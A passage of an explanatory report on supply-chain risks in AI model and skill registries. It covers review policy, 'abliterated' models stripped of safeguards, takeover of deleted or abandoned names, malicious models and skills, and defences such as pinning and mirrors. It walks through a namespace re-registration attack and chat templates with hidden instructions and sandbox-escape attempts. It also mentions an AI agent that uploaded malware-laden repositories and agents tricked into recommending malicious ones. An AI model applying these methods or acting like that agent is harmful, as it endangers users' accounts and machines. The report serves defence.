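None of the three reliably protects users from a remote server that changes its behaviour. A directory could repeat its tests at random times from accounts that the developer doesn't know about, though this would still miss a server that only saves the data it receives. The directory could also run approved server code on its own machines. That would stop the developer from changing the code after approval, but it would be expensive, and many companies would refuse because their servers depend on private databases. In practice, users of a remote server have to trust its operator and limit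 the data and permissions they give the server.

### Refusing components that are not malware

Reviewers also enforce rules about what a registry will distribute. ClawHub, for example, refused the browser skill that advertised getting past bot detection. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans "automation built to avoid detection", along with spam tools, fake engagement and covert monitoring. Koc and colleagues compare such skills to "potentially unwanted applications", a category antivirus companies use for programs that are objectionable but not malware.

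The refusal is defensible, since the skill could help its users abuse other people's websites. But ClawHub gave the skill the same "malicious" verdict as a program that steals passwords. A separate "against policy" label would be fairer to the publisher. It would also be more useful to someone who had already installed the skill and needs to know whether to change their passwords.

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse a wider range of components. OpenAI does not allow plugins to sell digital goods or subscriptions, and it can't approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money, generates images as its main purpose or contains paid product placements. Some of these rules also protect users, and would have excluded both money-making skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. Others exclude honest developers, such as a hobbyist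 with a useful connector for a service that has no official one.

Hugging Face faces the opposite criticism, that it rejects too little. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request.

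Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It left up the same developer's other "abliterated" and "unrestricted" models, as well as another developer's GLM-5.3 version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only the first model.

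The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model was designed for. Reviewers can't tell this from the weights, so they have to rely heavily on the name and the model card. If Hugging Face acted only on explicit advertising, a publisher could upload the same weights under a neutral description. A rule based on capability would be harder to evade, but the site would have to test each model and decide how much help with hacking is too much. Such a rule could also exclude models that security professionals use for authorised testing.

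### The case for open publication and the case for gatekeeping

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, calls safeguards "censorship". He argues that removing them merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not mean that anyone will use it to do harm. On this view, responsibility lies with the person who misuses the answers. OpenClaw, which operates ClawHub, is more cautious. It keeps the registry open to publishers but considers guardrails necessary where people search for and install components.

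Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a site offering models without safeguards is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward is concerned about scale, because determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but a public registry gives the finished model to everyone else too. The models can also cause real harm. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once its restrictions were removed. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, feels "a bit torn" about whether registries should host such models.

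OpenAI justifies its plugin rules by saying that ChatGPT users expect plugins to be safe, useful and respectful of their privacy, and that developers expect a fair and transparent process. Directory operators also keep a good deal of discretion. Anthropic doesn't have to list anything and may remove software at any time for any reason, so a developer whose business depends on a listing has little security. Both companies allow appeals of some decisions, but this only partly makes up for that insecurity.

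Requiring approval before publication is easier to justify for plugins and skills than for model weights. A reviewer can read a skill or test a plugin and learn something about what it will do, and a harmful plugin or skill can act immediately through the user's accounts. Reviewing weights takes as much time and reveals much less, so requiring approval for every model would delay honest publishers without making users much safer from backdoors. Models that openly advertise criminal uses are an exception, because a reviewer can identify them from the model card in a minute.

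A registry can apply different review policies to different components. Anthropic lists most connectors after an automated scan and reserves human review for those that seem most useful. Choosing components for review by popularity would also make fake downloads riskier for attackers, since a malicious skill that reached the top of the rankings would attract a reviewer as well as victims. The review would have to happen before the component reached the top, or it could come too late, as it would have for the fake Privacy Filter.

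## Abandoned components and their new owners

Approval loses much of its value when a component changes owners. An abandoned component usually keeps its name for years after its owner has left. Programs still request that name, tutorials still link to it, and indexes may still show its past installation count. An attacker who gains control of the name reaches users who already trust the component, without needing fake downloads or a look-alike name.

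The three main ways for an attacker to gain that control are re-registering a deleted account, recreating a code repository that an index still points to, and asking for the component through a formal adoption procedure.

### Re-registering a deleted account

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how the first route worked on Hugging Face. The two researchers, from Unit 42, illustrate it with an invented company called DentalAI:

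1. DentalAI publishes a model, and other developers write its full name, DentalAI/toothfAIry, into their programs.
2. The company deletes its account, which makes the name DentalAI available again.
3. An attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry.
4. The next program that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry downloads the attacker's files.

Between the second and third steps, programs that request the model get a "not found" error, so somebody may notice that the owner has gone. Users get no such warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The redirect keeps programs working after a company merges or changes its name. But if the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker can upload a harmful model at the old address. That model takes priority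 over the redirect, so programs switch to it from the genuine one without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI put a green check mark on models that Google had verified could run on the service. Several models still had the mark after their owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted accounts' names and uploaded a replacement model that opened a connection to their server. Deploying it through Vertex AI gave them access to the container (an isolated environment) in which it ran.

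The check mark had therefore passed to a model that Google had never verified. Its Hugging Face page showed no likes, but a user who chose the model from Google's catalogue had little reason to look there.

The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint (the service that runs the model). These permissions gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

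Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for programs that load Hugging Face models and found thousands that used model names an attacker could register, including some well-known projects. Some used such a name by default, so a user might never have typed or seen it. Kaggle also listed several vulnerable models. The researchers did not report any attack by anyone else.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents users from deploying them. This greatly shortens the period of risk, but an attacker might re-register a name between two checks, and a check that looked only at whether the account exists would miss this.

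Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described no comparable change by either company and said the risk remained. They described Hugging Face's rule on freed names in September 2025, and the rule may have changed since. Developers can check their own programs for warning signs. A deleted model produces an error, while a transferred one redirects to a different owner and the old owner's page is missing.

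### Taking over a repository that an index points to

Skill indexes have a similar weakness because they depend on GitHub names. When a user renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address, but somebody else can register the old username. If that person creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops, and any index that still lists the old address sends its users to the new repository.

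GitHub retires a repository's name once the repository reaches a certain number of downloads, which stops an attacker from reusing it. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory had this protection. They registered the abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names in GitHub's form for creating a repository, to see whether GitHub would allow them. They did not create the repositories, so the existing redirects kept working. The researchers have kept the usernames of the vulnerable repositories so that nobody else can register them.

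Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills depended on them, 77 listed on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The most popular of the seven repositories had 159 stars. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, so most takeovers would have reached few people, but one skill had 2,032 downloads.

The 121 skills were only about 0.1% of the entries the researchers had gathered from the two indexes. The true number of vulnerable skills was probably higher, because the researchers had to register each GitHub account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. More skills become vulnerable whenever their owners rename accounts, so a single check isn't enough.

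ClawHub's users face less risk from this route because the registry distributes its own copies of skills, which don't change when a GitHub account is renamed. To replace them, an attacker would need access to the publisher's ClawHub account. However, ClawHub uses GitHub for logins. If a registry that does this identified publishers by username alone, rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each account, whoever registered a freed username could log in as the previous publisher.

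An index can also keep copies without requiring publishers to upload anything. Holzbauer and colleagues compare Skills.sh with the Go programming language's module system, which also has no separate publisher login but stores copies of the modules people request. They recommended that the affected indexes distribute skills directly. This would require more storage and make the indexes responsible for the files, but it would also fix many of their broken links.

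### Adoption on the Arch User Repository

The fullest record of attacks through formal adoption comes from outside AI registries. The Arch User Repository (AUR) is a community collection of scripts that download, build and install software on the Arch Linux operating system. ArchWiki's *AUR submission guidelines* warn that the scripts are unofficial and have not been thoroughly vetted. On 22 July 2026, Arch Linux counted 109,297 packages in the AUR, of which 13,220 (12%) were orphans, meaning they had no maintainer.

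Adoption exists to keep such packages working. Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* describes the procedure as it stood before the suspension:

1. A maintainer steps down, and the AUR marks the package as orphaned.
2. Another registered user adopts it and becomes its maintainer.
3. The new maintainer publishes updated build instructions under the old name.
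4. People who already have the package receive the new version when they update.

These steps did not require an attacker to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the site. In June 2026, attackers adopted orphaned packages in bulk and changed their build instructions to install a malicious npm package, which stole credentials and hid itself. Help Net Security's *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware with root privileges* (2026) cites researchers' estimate that the campaign may have affected around 1,500 packages. If there were about as many orphans in June as in July, that was roughly one orphan in nine. The number of people who installed the altered versions is unknown.

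Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* warned users that they might have trouble creating accounts, adopting packages and publishing updates while staff dealt with the attack. New registrations stopped. According to Fikar's *AUR opět s malware, zákaz adopce balíčků*, they reopened on 13 July with small changes that did not work. Those changes included requiring new users to verify an email address and rejecting disposable ones, according to Arch Linux's release notes (2026) for the version of the AUR's software released that day. Another release, on 26 July, stopped people from registering repeatedly with variants of one address.

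By 30 July attackers were adopting packages again. They changed the build instructions to download unfamiliar program files, and when staff banned their accounts, they continued with new ones. The July wave affected at least 27 packages, according to iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave*. Arch Linux suspended adoption on 30 July and stopped all uploads a few days later, which also shut out honest maintainers. One of them, ViGA-FR (2026), wrote in *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error* that they had been unable to publish for several days and thought the account was stuck.

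Since version 6.5.0 of the AUR's software, released on 11 August, one of the site's Package Maintainers has to review each adoption. The site also rejects changes to a package that has no maintainer. Version 6.5.1, released on 8 September, stopped people from becoming the maintainer of a deleted package by uploading to its old name.

These releases show how the software handles adoption, but not whether Arch Linux is accepting requests again. New registrations were still closed in early September, when Felixoid asked in *Closed AUR registrations* how a colleague without an account could help maintain their packages. A forum administrator replied that version 6.5.1 would make abandoned packages harder to abuse, but might not be enough to reopen registration.

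In a later attack, on 13 October, someone uploaded 15 fake copies of yay, a popular tool for installing AUR packages, under names such as "yyay" and "yayy". Starry Hope's *Install AUR Packages Safely on Arch and Omarchy* reports that the AUR's staff deleted them within about 46 minutes of the first warning. This attack did not require adopting a package, but the fakes could reach only people who mistyped the name, while a taken-over package reaches people who installed the real package months earlier.

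### How the routes compare

The table treats deleted and transferred models separately because their users see different things.

| Route | What the user sees | Who controls the files | What the new owner inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-registered account, deleted model | An error until the attacker uploads a replacement | The new account holder | The name, links and programs that request it |
| Re-registered account, transferred model | No interruption | The new account holder, instead of the account that received the model | The same, with users who never saw an error |
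| Recreated code repository | The usual index entry | Whoever holds the old GitHub username | The index entry and probably its installation count, but not the GitHub stars |
| Formal adoption | An ordinary update | The new maintainer, with the site's approval | The package itself, with its name, history, votes and installed users |

Formal adoption is the most useful route for an attacker, since the component keeps its whole record and existing users receive the attack as an update. It is also the easiest route for a site to control, because the site must approve each request. Someone who re-registers a GitHub username does not need the registry's approval, and the registry's operators may never find out.

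### Dormant names on AI registries

The AUR's experience doesn't apply directly to Hugging Face, where the current owner has to start a transfer. An outsider therefore can't obtain a model just because its maintainer has stopped replying. An owner can still give or sell a model to someone dishonest. The redirect would then send anyone using the old name to the new owner's version, even if nobody had re-registered the old account.

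A company's claim to a name already taken on ClawHub may concern only a trademark, but granting it can have much wider effects if the name already has users. Staff would need to decide whether to give the company only the name or also the existing plugins and the ability to update them. The company may have a good right to the name but no connection to the software someone else published under it.

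The MCP Registry's identity check ties some names to web domains, which raises a different problem. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires and anybody can buy it. The buyer could then pass a check that tests only who controls the domain today. To distinguish the buyer from the original publisher, the registry would need other evidence, such as a signature made with a key the publisher had used before.

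Someone who buys the expired domain of a remote MCP server might not need to deal with the registry. Agents that already have the server's address in their settings would keep contacting it, and the buyer could set up a server there to receive their requests, which might include private data or login tokens. A registry could reduce this risk by checking for expired domains and flagging the affected entries, but it couldn't change the settings on users' machines.

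### The case for adoption

A rule that nobody may take over a component would prevent these attacks, but it would leave users with software that nobody repairs. A plugin stops working when the service it connects to changes its interface. If someone finds a security flaw in an abandoned plugin, users remain exposed until they learn of the flaw and replace the plugin. Adoption lets one volunteer fix the component for everyone who has it.

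The April 2026 version of *AUR submission guidelines* told people to adopt an unmaintained package instead of uploading a duplicate. This kept the collection easier to search, and users did not have to find out which of several versions still worked.

Opponents of adoption think the risk is too great. In *Solution to the AUR crisis* (2026), a forum user asked why anyone should be able to adopt a package that thousands of people have installed. Someone who wants to continue the work could instead publish a fork, a separate copy that is developed independently. Users of the old package would then get the new maintainer's updates only if they chose to switch to the fork.

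A fork under a new name gives users more control, but many won't hear about it. They may keep using the abandoned version and miss a security fix. Impostors can also take advantage of new names, as the fake copies of yay show. A registry could reduce both problems by having staff check a proposed successor and then link to it from the old component's page. The link would help people who visit the page, but programs that install updates automatically would also need to show it.

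Adoption makes most sense when a component needs urgent repairs and has many users who would not move to a fork. But attackers want these components most, so each adoption deserves a careful review.

### Reviewing the new owner

Reviewing adoptions takes far less work than reviewing every upload. The AUR had 69 Package Maintainers in July. If they had split 1,500 adoption requests equally, each would have had about 22 to review, which would have taken less than four hours at ten minutes per request. At the same rate, reviewing an adopter for each of the 13,220 orphans would have taken each maintainer about 32 hours. AI registries, by comparison, receive thousands of new components each week.

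But the harmful change comes after the adoption, so a reviewer who looks only at the request will not see it. A patient attacker could adopt a package, publish several useful updates and add malware months later. Reviewing the new maintainer's first few updates as well would catch attackers who add malware immediately, as those in June and July did, and would make others wait longer and publish harmless updates first.

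*[Proposal] Securing orphaned AUR packages and maintainer voting* suggested moving orphaned packages to a separate read-only collection and letting only established maintainers adopt from it. The community would vote on adoption requests from anyone else. Locking orphaned packages is a sensible default. Voting is a weaker safeguard because an attacker can buy accounts to vote with, as the trade in fake stars shows. It would also favour well-known maintainers over a newcomer who understands the software.

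### Waiting periods

In *Proposal* (2026), a June discussion on the AUR's mailing list, one contributor suggested a delay and a minimum account age for adoptions. Unlike human review, neither would give staff more work. A minimum age would have hindered the July attackers, who switched to newly created accounts after each ban. But attackers can create accounts early, and the AUR's email checks did not stop the July wave.

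The effect of a delay depends on whether anyone is warned during it. In 2023, a request to take over an AUR package from an unresponsive maintainer stayed locked for 14 days so that the maintainer could object. After that, anyone could adopt the package. This protected maintainers from losing a package during a short holiday, but it did not protect users from the next owner.

A delay before making a deleted Hugging Face name available again would work better for deleted models than for transferred ones. Programs that request a deleted model fail, so a delay of several months would give developers time to replace it. Programs that request a transferred model keep working, so their developers may still be unaware of the problem after a year.

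### Retiring names for good

Permanently retiring old names solves this problem for transferred models, because the redirect can continue for as long as the registry exists. Requests for a deleted model's name return an error, which is inconvenient but safe.

A registry could retire specific model names under an account instead of the entire account name. It could let someone new register DentalAI but stop them from creating a model called toothfAIry. GitHub takes this approach with popular repositories. A million retired names at 100 bytes each would take up about 100 megabytes, much less than most language models.

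The main difficulty is deciding which names to retire. If a registry retired every name ever used, pranksters could use up desirable names by registering and deleting them. Retiring only popular names requires a threshold. GitHub's threshold left the skill with 2,032 recorded downloads unprotected, so a lower one seems appropriate for skills. For full component names, a simpler rule would be to retire the name of any component that someone other than its owner has downloaded, which would inconvenience very few honest users. The original owner could still recover a name by proving their identity.

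Registries that delete abandoned components still need to retire their names. After the June attack, volunteers in *AUR garbage collection / orphan deletion requests* began identifying dead packages and asking the AUR to remove them. This leaves fewer orphans to adopt, but people may still have the deleted packages installed or mentioned in their scripts. If the site lets people reuse the names, an attacker could re-register a deleted package instead of adopting an orphaned one.

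### Resetting counts and notifying users

After a change of owner, a registry could reset the component's download count and remove its badges. That would have been appropriate for the Vertex AI check mark, which referred to files that no longer existed. A complete reset is harsher on honest new owners, since many people have found the component useful. The registry could instead show two figures, such as 2,000 installations in total and 12 since the new owner took over. New users would then see how much of the record belonged to the current maintainer.

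Changing the figures does not help people who already have the component and never look at its page. They need a notice in the software that installs updates. Yay can show users changes to an AUR package's build files, but does not by default. Starry Hope found that Omarchy, a system based on Arch Linux, updates AUR packages by accepting all of yay's default answers. A person who carefully checked a package one month could receive a new owner's version the next without seeing any changes.

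An effective notice of an ownership change would pause updates until the user accepted the new owner. Components change owners much less often than they change versions, so these alerts should be rare enough to get attention. The software would have to compare permanent account numbers rather than names, because a re-registered account has the same name as before. If an AI agent installs updates, the person responsible for the agent should decide whether to accept the new owner, because the agent might treat the component's old reputation as a reason to accept.

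### Finding orphans before attackers do

A registry could also look for neglected components before anyone tries to take them over. A contributor to *How (and not) to fix the AUR* (2026) proposed asking maintainers of apparently neglected packages to respond or publish an update within three months, and removing the packages of those who did not. The contributor also suggested using useless orphaned packages with inflated votes as decoys, so that staff would know to investigate if somebody adopted one.

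The contributor was unsure whether either idea would make much difference. A decoy might attract an honest volunteer, and publishing fake votes would be awkward for a site trying to make its figures trustworthy. Contacting maintainers seems more useful for plugins and skills, but it would need different rules for model weights. A plugin that hasn't been updated for two years may well be broken, but a model may simply not have needed an update.

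### Freezing weights and maintaining code

Model weights do not deteriorate, so if a model's owner disappears, the registry can lock the files and users can keep running exactly the model they chose. There is rarely a good reason to let a stranger replace the weights under the same name, because someone with an improved model can publish it separately and users can compare the two.

Adopting weights would also be more dangerous than adopting an AUR package, because a reviewer can read each line an adopter changes in a build script but can't check changed weights that way.

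The code around the weights needs maintenance. A repository's custom Python files may stop working with newer versions of the transformers library or turn out to have a security flaw. Chat templates sometimes contain mistakes too. A registry could freeze the weights and let a new maintainer publish repaired code that loads them by their hash. Reviewers would then have to examine only the code, which they can read, and users could confirm that the weights had not changed.

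Some orphaned models would be unsafe to keep available even if frozen, because freezing preserves any harmful instructions in a pickle file and any backdoor in the weights. If someone discovers such a problem after the owner has left, the registry's staff have to act in the owner's place.

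## Removing bad components and limiting harm to users

Removing a harmful component from a registry stops new downloads there, but it doesn't affect copies already on users' machines or other sites. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how early someone notices the problem.

### From report to takedown

Security companies and independent researchers found most of the harmful components described so far, often by scanning a whole registry. Ordinary users can also report components, but they may be wrong. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a public discussion on Hugging Face, a user reported a repository that seemed to contain malware. Its owner replied that the 44-byte file demonstrated a flaw in a program that reads GGUF files, as the repository's page explained. The user withdrew the report. A registry that removed everything users reported would lose legitimate security research, and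 dishonest publishers could use false reports against competitors.

The mildest response to a justified report is a warning. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model whose pickle files searched the user's machine and contacted outside servers. When Ali reported it on 5 May, Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A registry can also hide a component while staff investigate, as ClawHub does after a severe finding. It can also disable the component and ban the publisher's account.

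After removing a malicious package, the JavaScript registry npm puts a harmless placeholder under the old name, which stops anyone else from taking it. It replaced a fake version of Claude Code this way in October 2025, according to MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025).

Attackers who expect to lose their accounts can prepare replacements. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that Hugging Face removed a dataset repository that was distributing Android malware through a fake security app, but a new repository then appeared with different icons and the same malicious code.

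A larger operation in late November 2026 used 175 Hugging Face accounts to publish 3,501 pages advertising fake game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) says most of the accounts were registered the year before, so a minimum account age would not have stopped them. JFrog, which discovered the pages, thinks the attackers expected each batch to last only a couple of days. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog's report.

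### How long harmful components stay up

The table covers cases with at least some public information about timing. "Unknown" means that the published accounts give no date or figure.

| Component | Uploaded | Removed | Time online | Downloads by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 repositories made by an AI agent | 24 November 2026 | Same day | Under a day | Unknown |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Unknown | By 8 May 2026 | Unknown | About 244,000, probably inflated |
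| Fake Qwen2 model | 27 March 2026 | After a report on 30 March | At least three days | 108 when found |
| Five malicious GGUF models | 21–24 November 2026 | 28 or 29 November | Four to eight days | 2,807 |
| Copy of one of those models on Ollama | Unknown | Still online on 29 November | Unknown | 173 on that date |
| Android malware in a dataset repository | Unknown | Unknown | About a month | Unknown |
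| Fake Claude Code on npm | August 2025 | By 30 October 2025 | Two to three months | 435 |
| "clawhub" skill | Unknown | 3 February 2026 | Unknown | 7,743 the day before |
| omnicogg skill | Unknown | After mid-May 2026 | At least six weeks after the first report | Over 5,000 by March |
| Copy of a fake coding skill, ponytail, on Skills.sh | Unknown | Still listed on 29 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
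| Two nullifAI models | Unknown | By 10 February 2025 | Over eight months | Unknown |

The removal date for the GGUF models is uncertain. 黃 gives 29 November, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), dated 28 November, already describes them as disabled. The age of the Android repository comes from SecurityWeek.

Most of the delay in the longest Hugging Face cases came before anyone reported the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* gives unusually complete dates for 42 fake login pages on the site. Aikido Security found and reported them on 16 October 2026, and all were offline by 29 October. But 23 had been published more than a year earlier, and removing them as soon as they were reported would have taken them offline less than two weeks sooner.

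People can keep downloading a bad component after a report is public if the registry responds slowly. The five GGUF models gained 379 downloads, about 14% of their total, after Düzgün counted them on 27 November. Downloads of the fake Claude Code package more than doubled, from 207 to 435, between its discovery and its removal. Some of these later downloads may have come from researchers rather than victims.

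The table probably makes registries look faster than they are, because a component that nobody has discovered can't appear in it.

### Copies that survive

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, identified the Ollama copy without downloading it, by matching its hash exactly to the one Düzgün had published. Ollama, which distributes models for local use, could have made the same comparison automatically. If registries shared the hashes of files they had removed, each could block identical copies within minutes. An attacker could evade this block by changing a single byte, but it would still stop copies made by people who don't know about the malware.

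Converted copies need more thought because conversion may remove one danger and preserve another. A program that reads only a GGUF file's weights and metadata would drop malware attached to the end of the file, but it would normally keep the chat template, including any hidden instructions. A backdoor in the weights could also survive conversion, and a model fine-tuned from the original might inherit it. Neither the converted copy nor the fine-tuned model would match the original's hash, so to identify them the registry would have to rely on the base model the publisher states or on a test of whether one model descends from another.

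Skills spread through copied repositories. In the TrojanPony campaign, an attacker published altered versions of popular coding skills on GitHub between 26 July and 1 August 2026, according to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* (2026). The altered versions worked like the originals but installed a password-stealing program on Windows. The attacker's account has since disappeared, but Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that 413 copies of the repositories were still online in late November. Skills.sh listed one of them as having passed three security audits. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that AIR Security, the company that investigated the campaign, did not confirm whether the listing remained after 29 November.

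Index sites can also copy the attacker's instructions. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit, and more than 600 listings for them on public AI registries. Some registries reproduced the repository's README file, including its harmful download link, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). A link to a server outside GitHub may keep working after GitHub removes the repository.

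Publishers also have difficulty withdrawing their own models once other people have copied them. Microsoft researchers removed WizardLM 2 within hours of its release in April 2024 because they had missed a required toxicity test. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reports that other people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again.

Differences between registries' rules can also keep banned models available. After CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned models for making deepfakes of real people, users uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that the publication sent it links to in July 2025. These models had broken Hugging Face's rules.

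### Warning people who already have the files

No AI registry appears to notify everyone who downloaded a component that it later removed, or to disable installed skills remotely. In the cases above, the warnings came from researchers and journalists. HiddenLayer, for example, published its advisory partly for people who had downloaded the fake Privacy Filter before it was removed.

Hugging Face could contact account holders, but it can't email people who download models without logging in. A loading library could check each model's hash against a list of withdrawn files before opening the model, and a skill manager could do the same for skills at startup.

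Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious. A similar system for skills would protect people who never read security news, but a mistaken verdict could disable a tool that a business needs. ClawHub's "suspicious" label, which covers more than a third of its skills, would be far too broad a basis for automatic removal. A warning would be enough for those skills, with remote disabling reserved for confirmed malware.

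Companies often learn about problems in ordinary software through CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities. A flaw in a model-loading library can receive one, but malicious weights generally don't, because CVE numbers identify flaws in products rather than malicious files. ThreatRoundup reports no CVE for the models that the AI agent uploaded.

OpenSSF maintains a public list of malicious packages from npm, PyPI and other software registries, and gives each entry an identifier. No equivalent list for model weights seems to be in wide use, so a company must search its machines for the names and hashes in individual advisories. A useful list of models would also need to link each bad model to its known copies and descendants, which have different hashes.

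Deleting the component may not end the attack. TrojanPony's malware created four scheduled tasks to restart itself, so removing the skill would leave the malware running. Changing passwords isn't always enough, because some malware steals active login sessions, which can let an attacker into an account without the password. Island advises isolating the machine and revoking those sessions and all access tokens, Help Net Security reports. Users should revoke access and change passwords from another device, since malware on the infected machine could steal the new passwords.

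### Responsibility under registry terms and EU law

Hugging Face's terms of service have long made uploaders responsible for their content and offered the service "as is". The company can enforce its rules against an uploader, as it did with the fake Privacy Filter, but doing so does not compensate victims. A person whose passwords are stolen would usually have to seek compensation from an unidentified attacker.

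The EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum duties for hosts. Article 16 requires them to provide an electronic way to report illegal content and to notify the person who reported it, if identifiable, of their decision. Under Article 6, a host can avoid liability for illegal content it did not know about if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access once it knows, but the article sets no deadline in hours or days. Article 8 rules out a general obligation to monitor uploads, so the act does not require a registry to scan every model. When a host removes something, Article 17 generally requires it to give the uploader its reasons.

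If a platform where consumers buy from traders learns that a product or service sold through it was illegal, Article 32 requires it to inform consumers who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. This duty does not extend to free downloads from a hobbyist, because there is no trader and no purchase.

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly places duties on manufacturers that supply digital products commercially. Article 14 requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours, and to inform affected users. The act as adopted in 2024 applies these reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. According to its recitals, merely hosting products on an open repository does not count as making them available on the market, and supplying free software that its makers do not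 monetise is not a commercial activity. The act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether it covers model weights alone.

### Pinning by example

Users can prevent some of these problems before a registry acts. Pinning is the simplest protection against a component that changes after somebody has checked it. Suppose a company has tested DentalAI/toothfAIry, the invented model from the account-takeover example. Its program can request the model by name or add the full hash of the commit it tested:

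| What happens to the model | Request by name | Request by the tested commit |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner publishes an update | Returns the new files | Returns the tested files |
| Its owner deletes it | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker re-registers the account and uploads a replacement | Returns the attacker's files | Fails, or returns the tested files if the attacker restored the old history |

The attacker can't put different files under the tested commit's hash. If the company kept the tested files on its own machine, it can load them from there in all three cases.

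A pinned component can still change its behaviour if it fetches something while running, as the fake Privacy Filter's script did. Some Hugging Face models load custom Python code from a second repository, and that repository needs its own pin. Pinning doesn't work for a remote MCP server.

Pinning also preserves any problems in the tested version. A company that pinned one of the Mir2k models before 26 November would have avoided the trap in the template but kept the malware on its disks. A company that pinned the model after that date would have kept both the malware and the trap.

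### What each precaution costs and misses

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Unnoticed replacement of checked files | Somebody has to review and adopt fixes | Anything harmful in the pinned version |
| Formats that run no code | Code that runs when a weight file opens | Some older models need conversion | Backdoors, chat templates and separate Python files |
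| Refusing repository code | Malicious Python files supplied with a model | Some new model designs won't load | Pickle files and flaws in the loading library |
| An internal mirror | Installation of components nobody has approved | Storage and staff time | Whatever the reviewers miss |
| A delay before new versions | Attacks that others discover during the delay | Fixes and new features arrive later | Attacks that stay hidden for longer |
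| Isolation and few permissions | Access to unrelated files and accounts | Setup time and some lost functions | Misuse of the access that remains |

Safe formats and refusing to run repository code work best together, because each covers a gap the other leaves. Neither fully deals with chat templates. One of the AI agent's models had a template that tried to escape the restricted environment where templates normally run. The transformers library blocks this, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers process templates without those restrictions. A company can supply a template it has reviewed instead of using the one that comes with the model.

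An internal mirror, a company's own store of approved components, is especially useful when agents choose what to install. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT to find a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, and both recommended the same malicious repository first. An agent that can install only from the mirror could not act on that recommendation.

Storage is a modest part of the cost of a mirror. Faisal reports that Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. That is about 11 gigabytes each, so 100 average repositories would take up roughly 1.1 terabytes. Reviewing them costs more, and the company can't leave that to the registry's antivirus scan, which Cornelißen says covers only files under 2 gigabytes. The company also has to remove bad components from its mirror itself, because a takedown on Hugging Face doesn't delete the mirrored copy.

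A seven-day delay would have kept out the AI agent's repositories and probably the fake Qwen2 model and the fake Privacy Filter. It would have been barely long enough for the earliest of the five GGUF models. Even a month would not have stopped the nullifAI models. The delay must also restart whenever a file changes, since the Mir2k attacker added the trap days after the upload. Companies can exempt urgent security fixes, but somebody should examine those fixes first, because an attacker may describe a harmful update as urgent.

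Researchers found most of these attacks by scanning, so waiting before using new components can work even if many companies do it and fewer people try them immediately.

Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. A model that only answers questions on a local machine needs no internet access or saved passwords, so removing them causes little disruption. A server that downloads models needs some internet access but usually doesn't need permission to upload. The AI agent's malware sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so a rule that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the data out.

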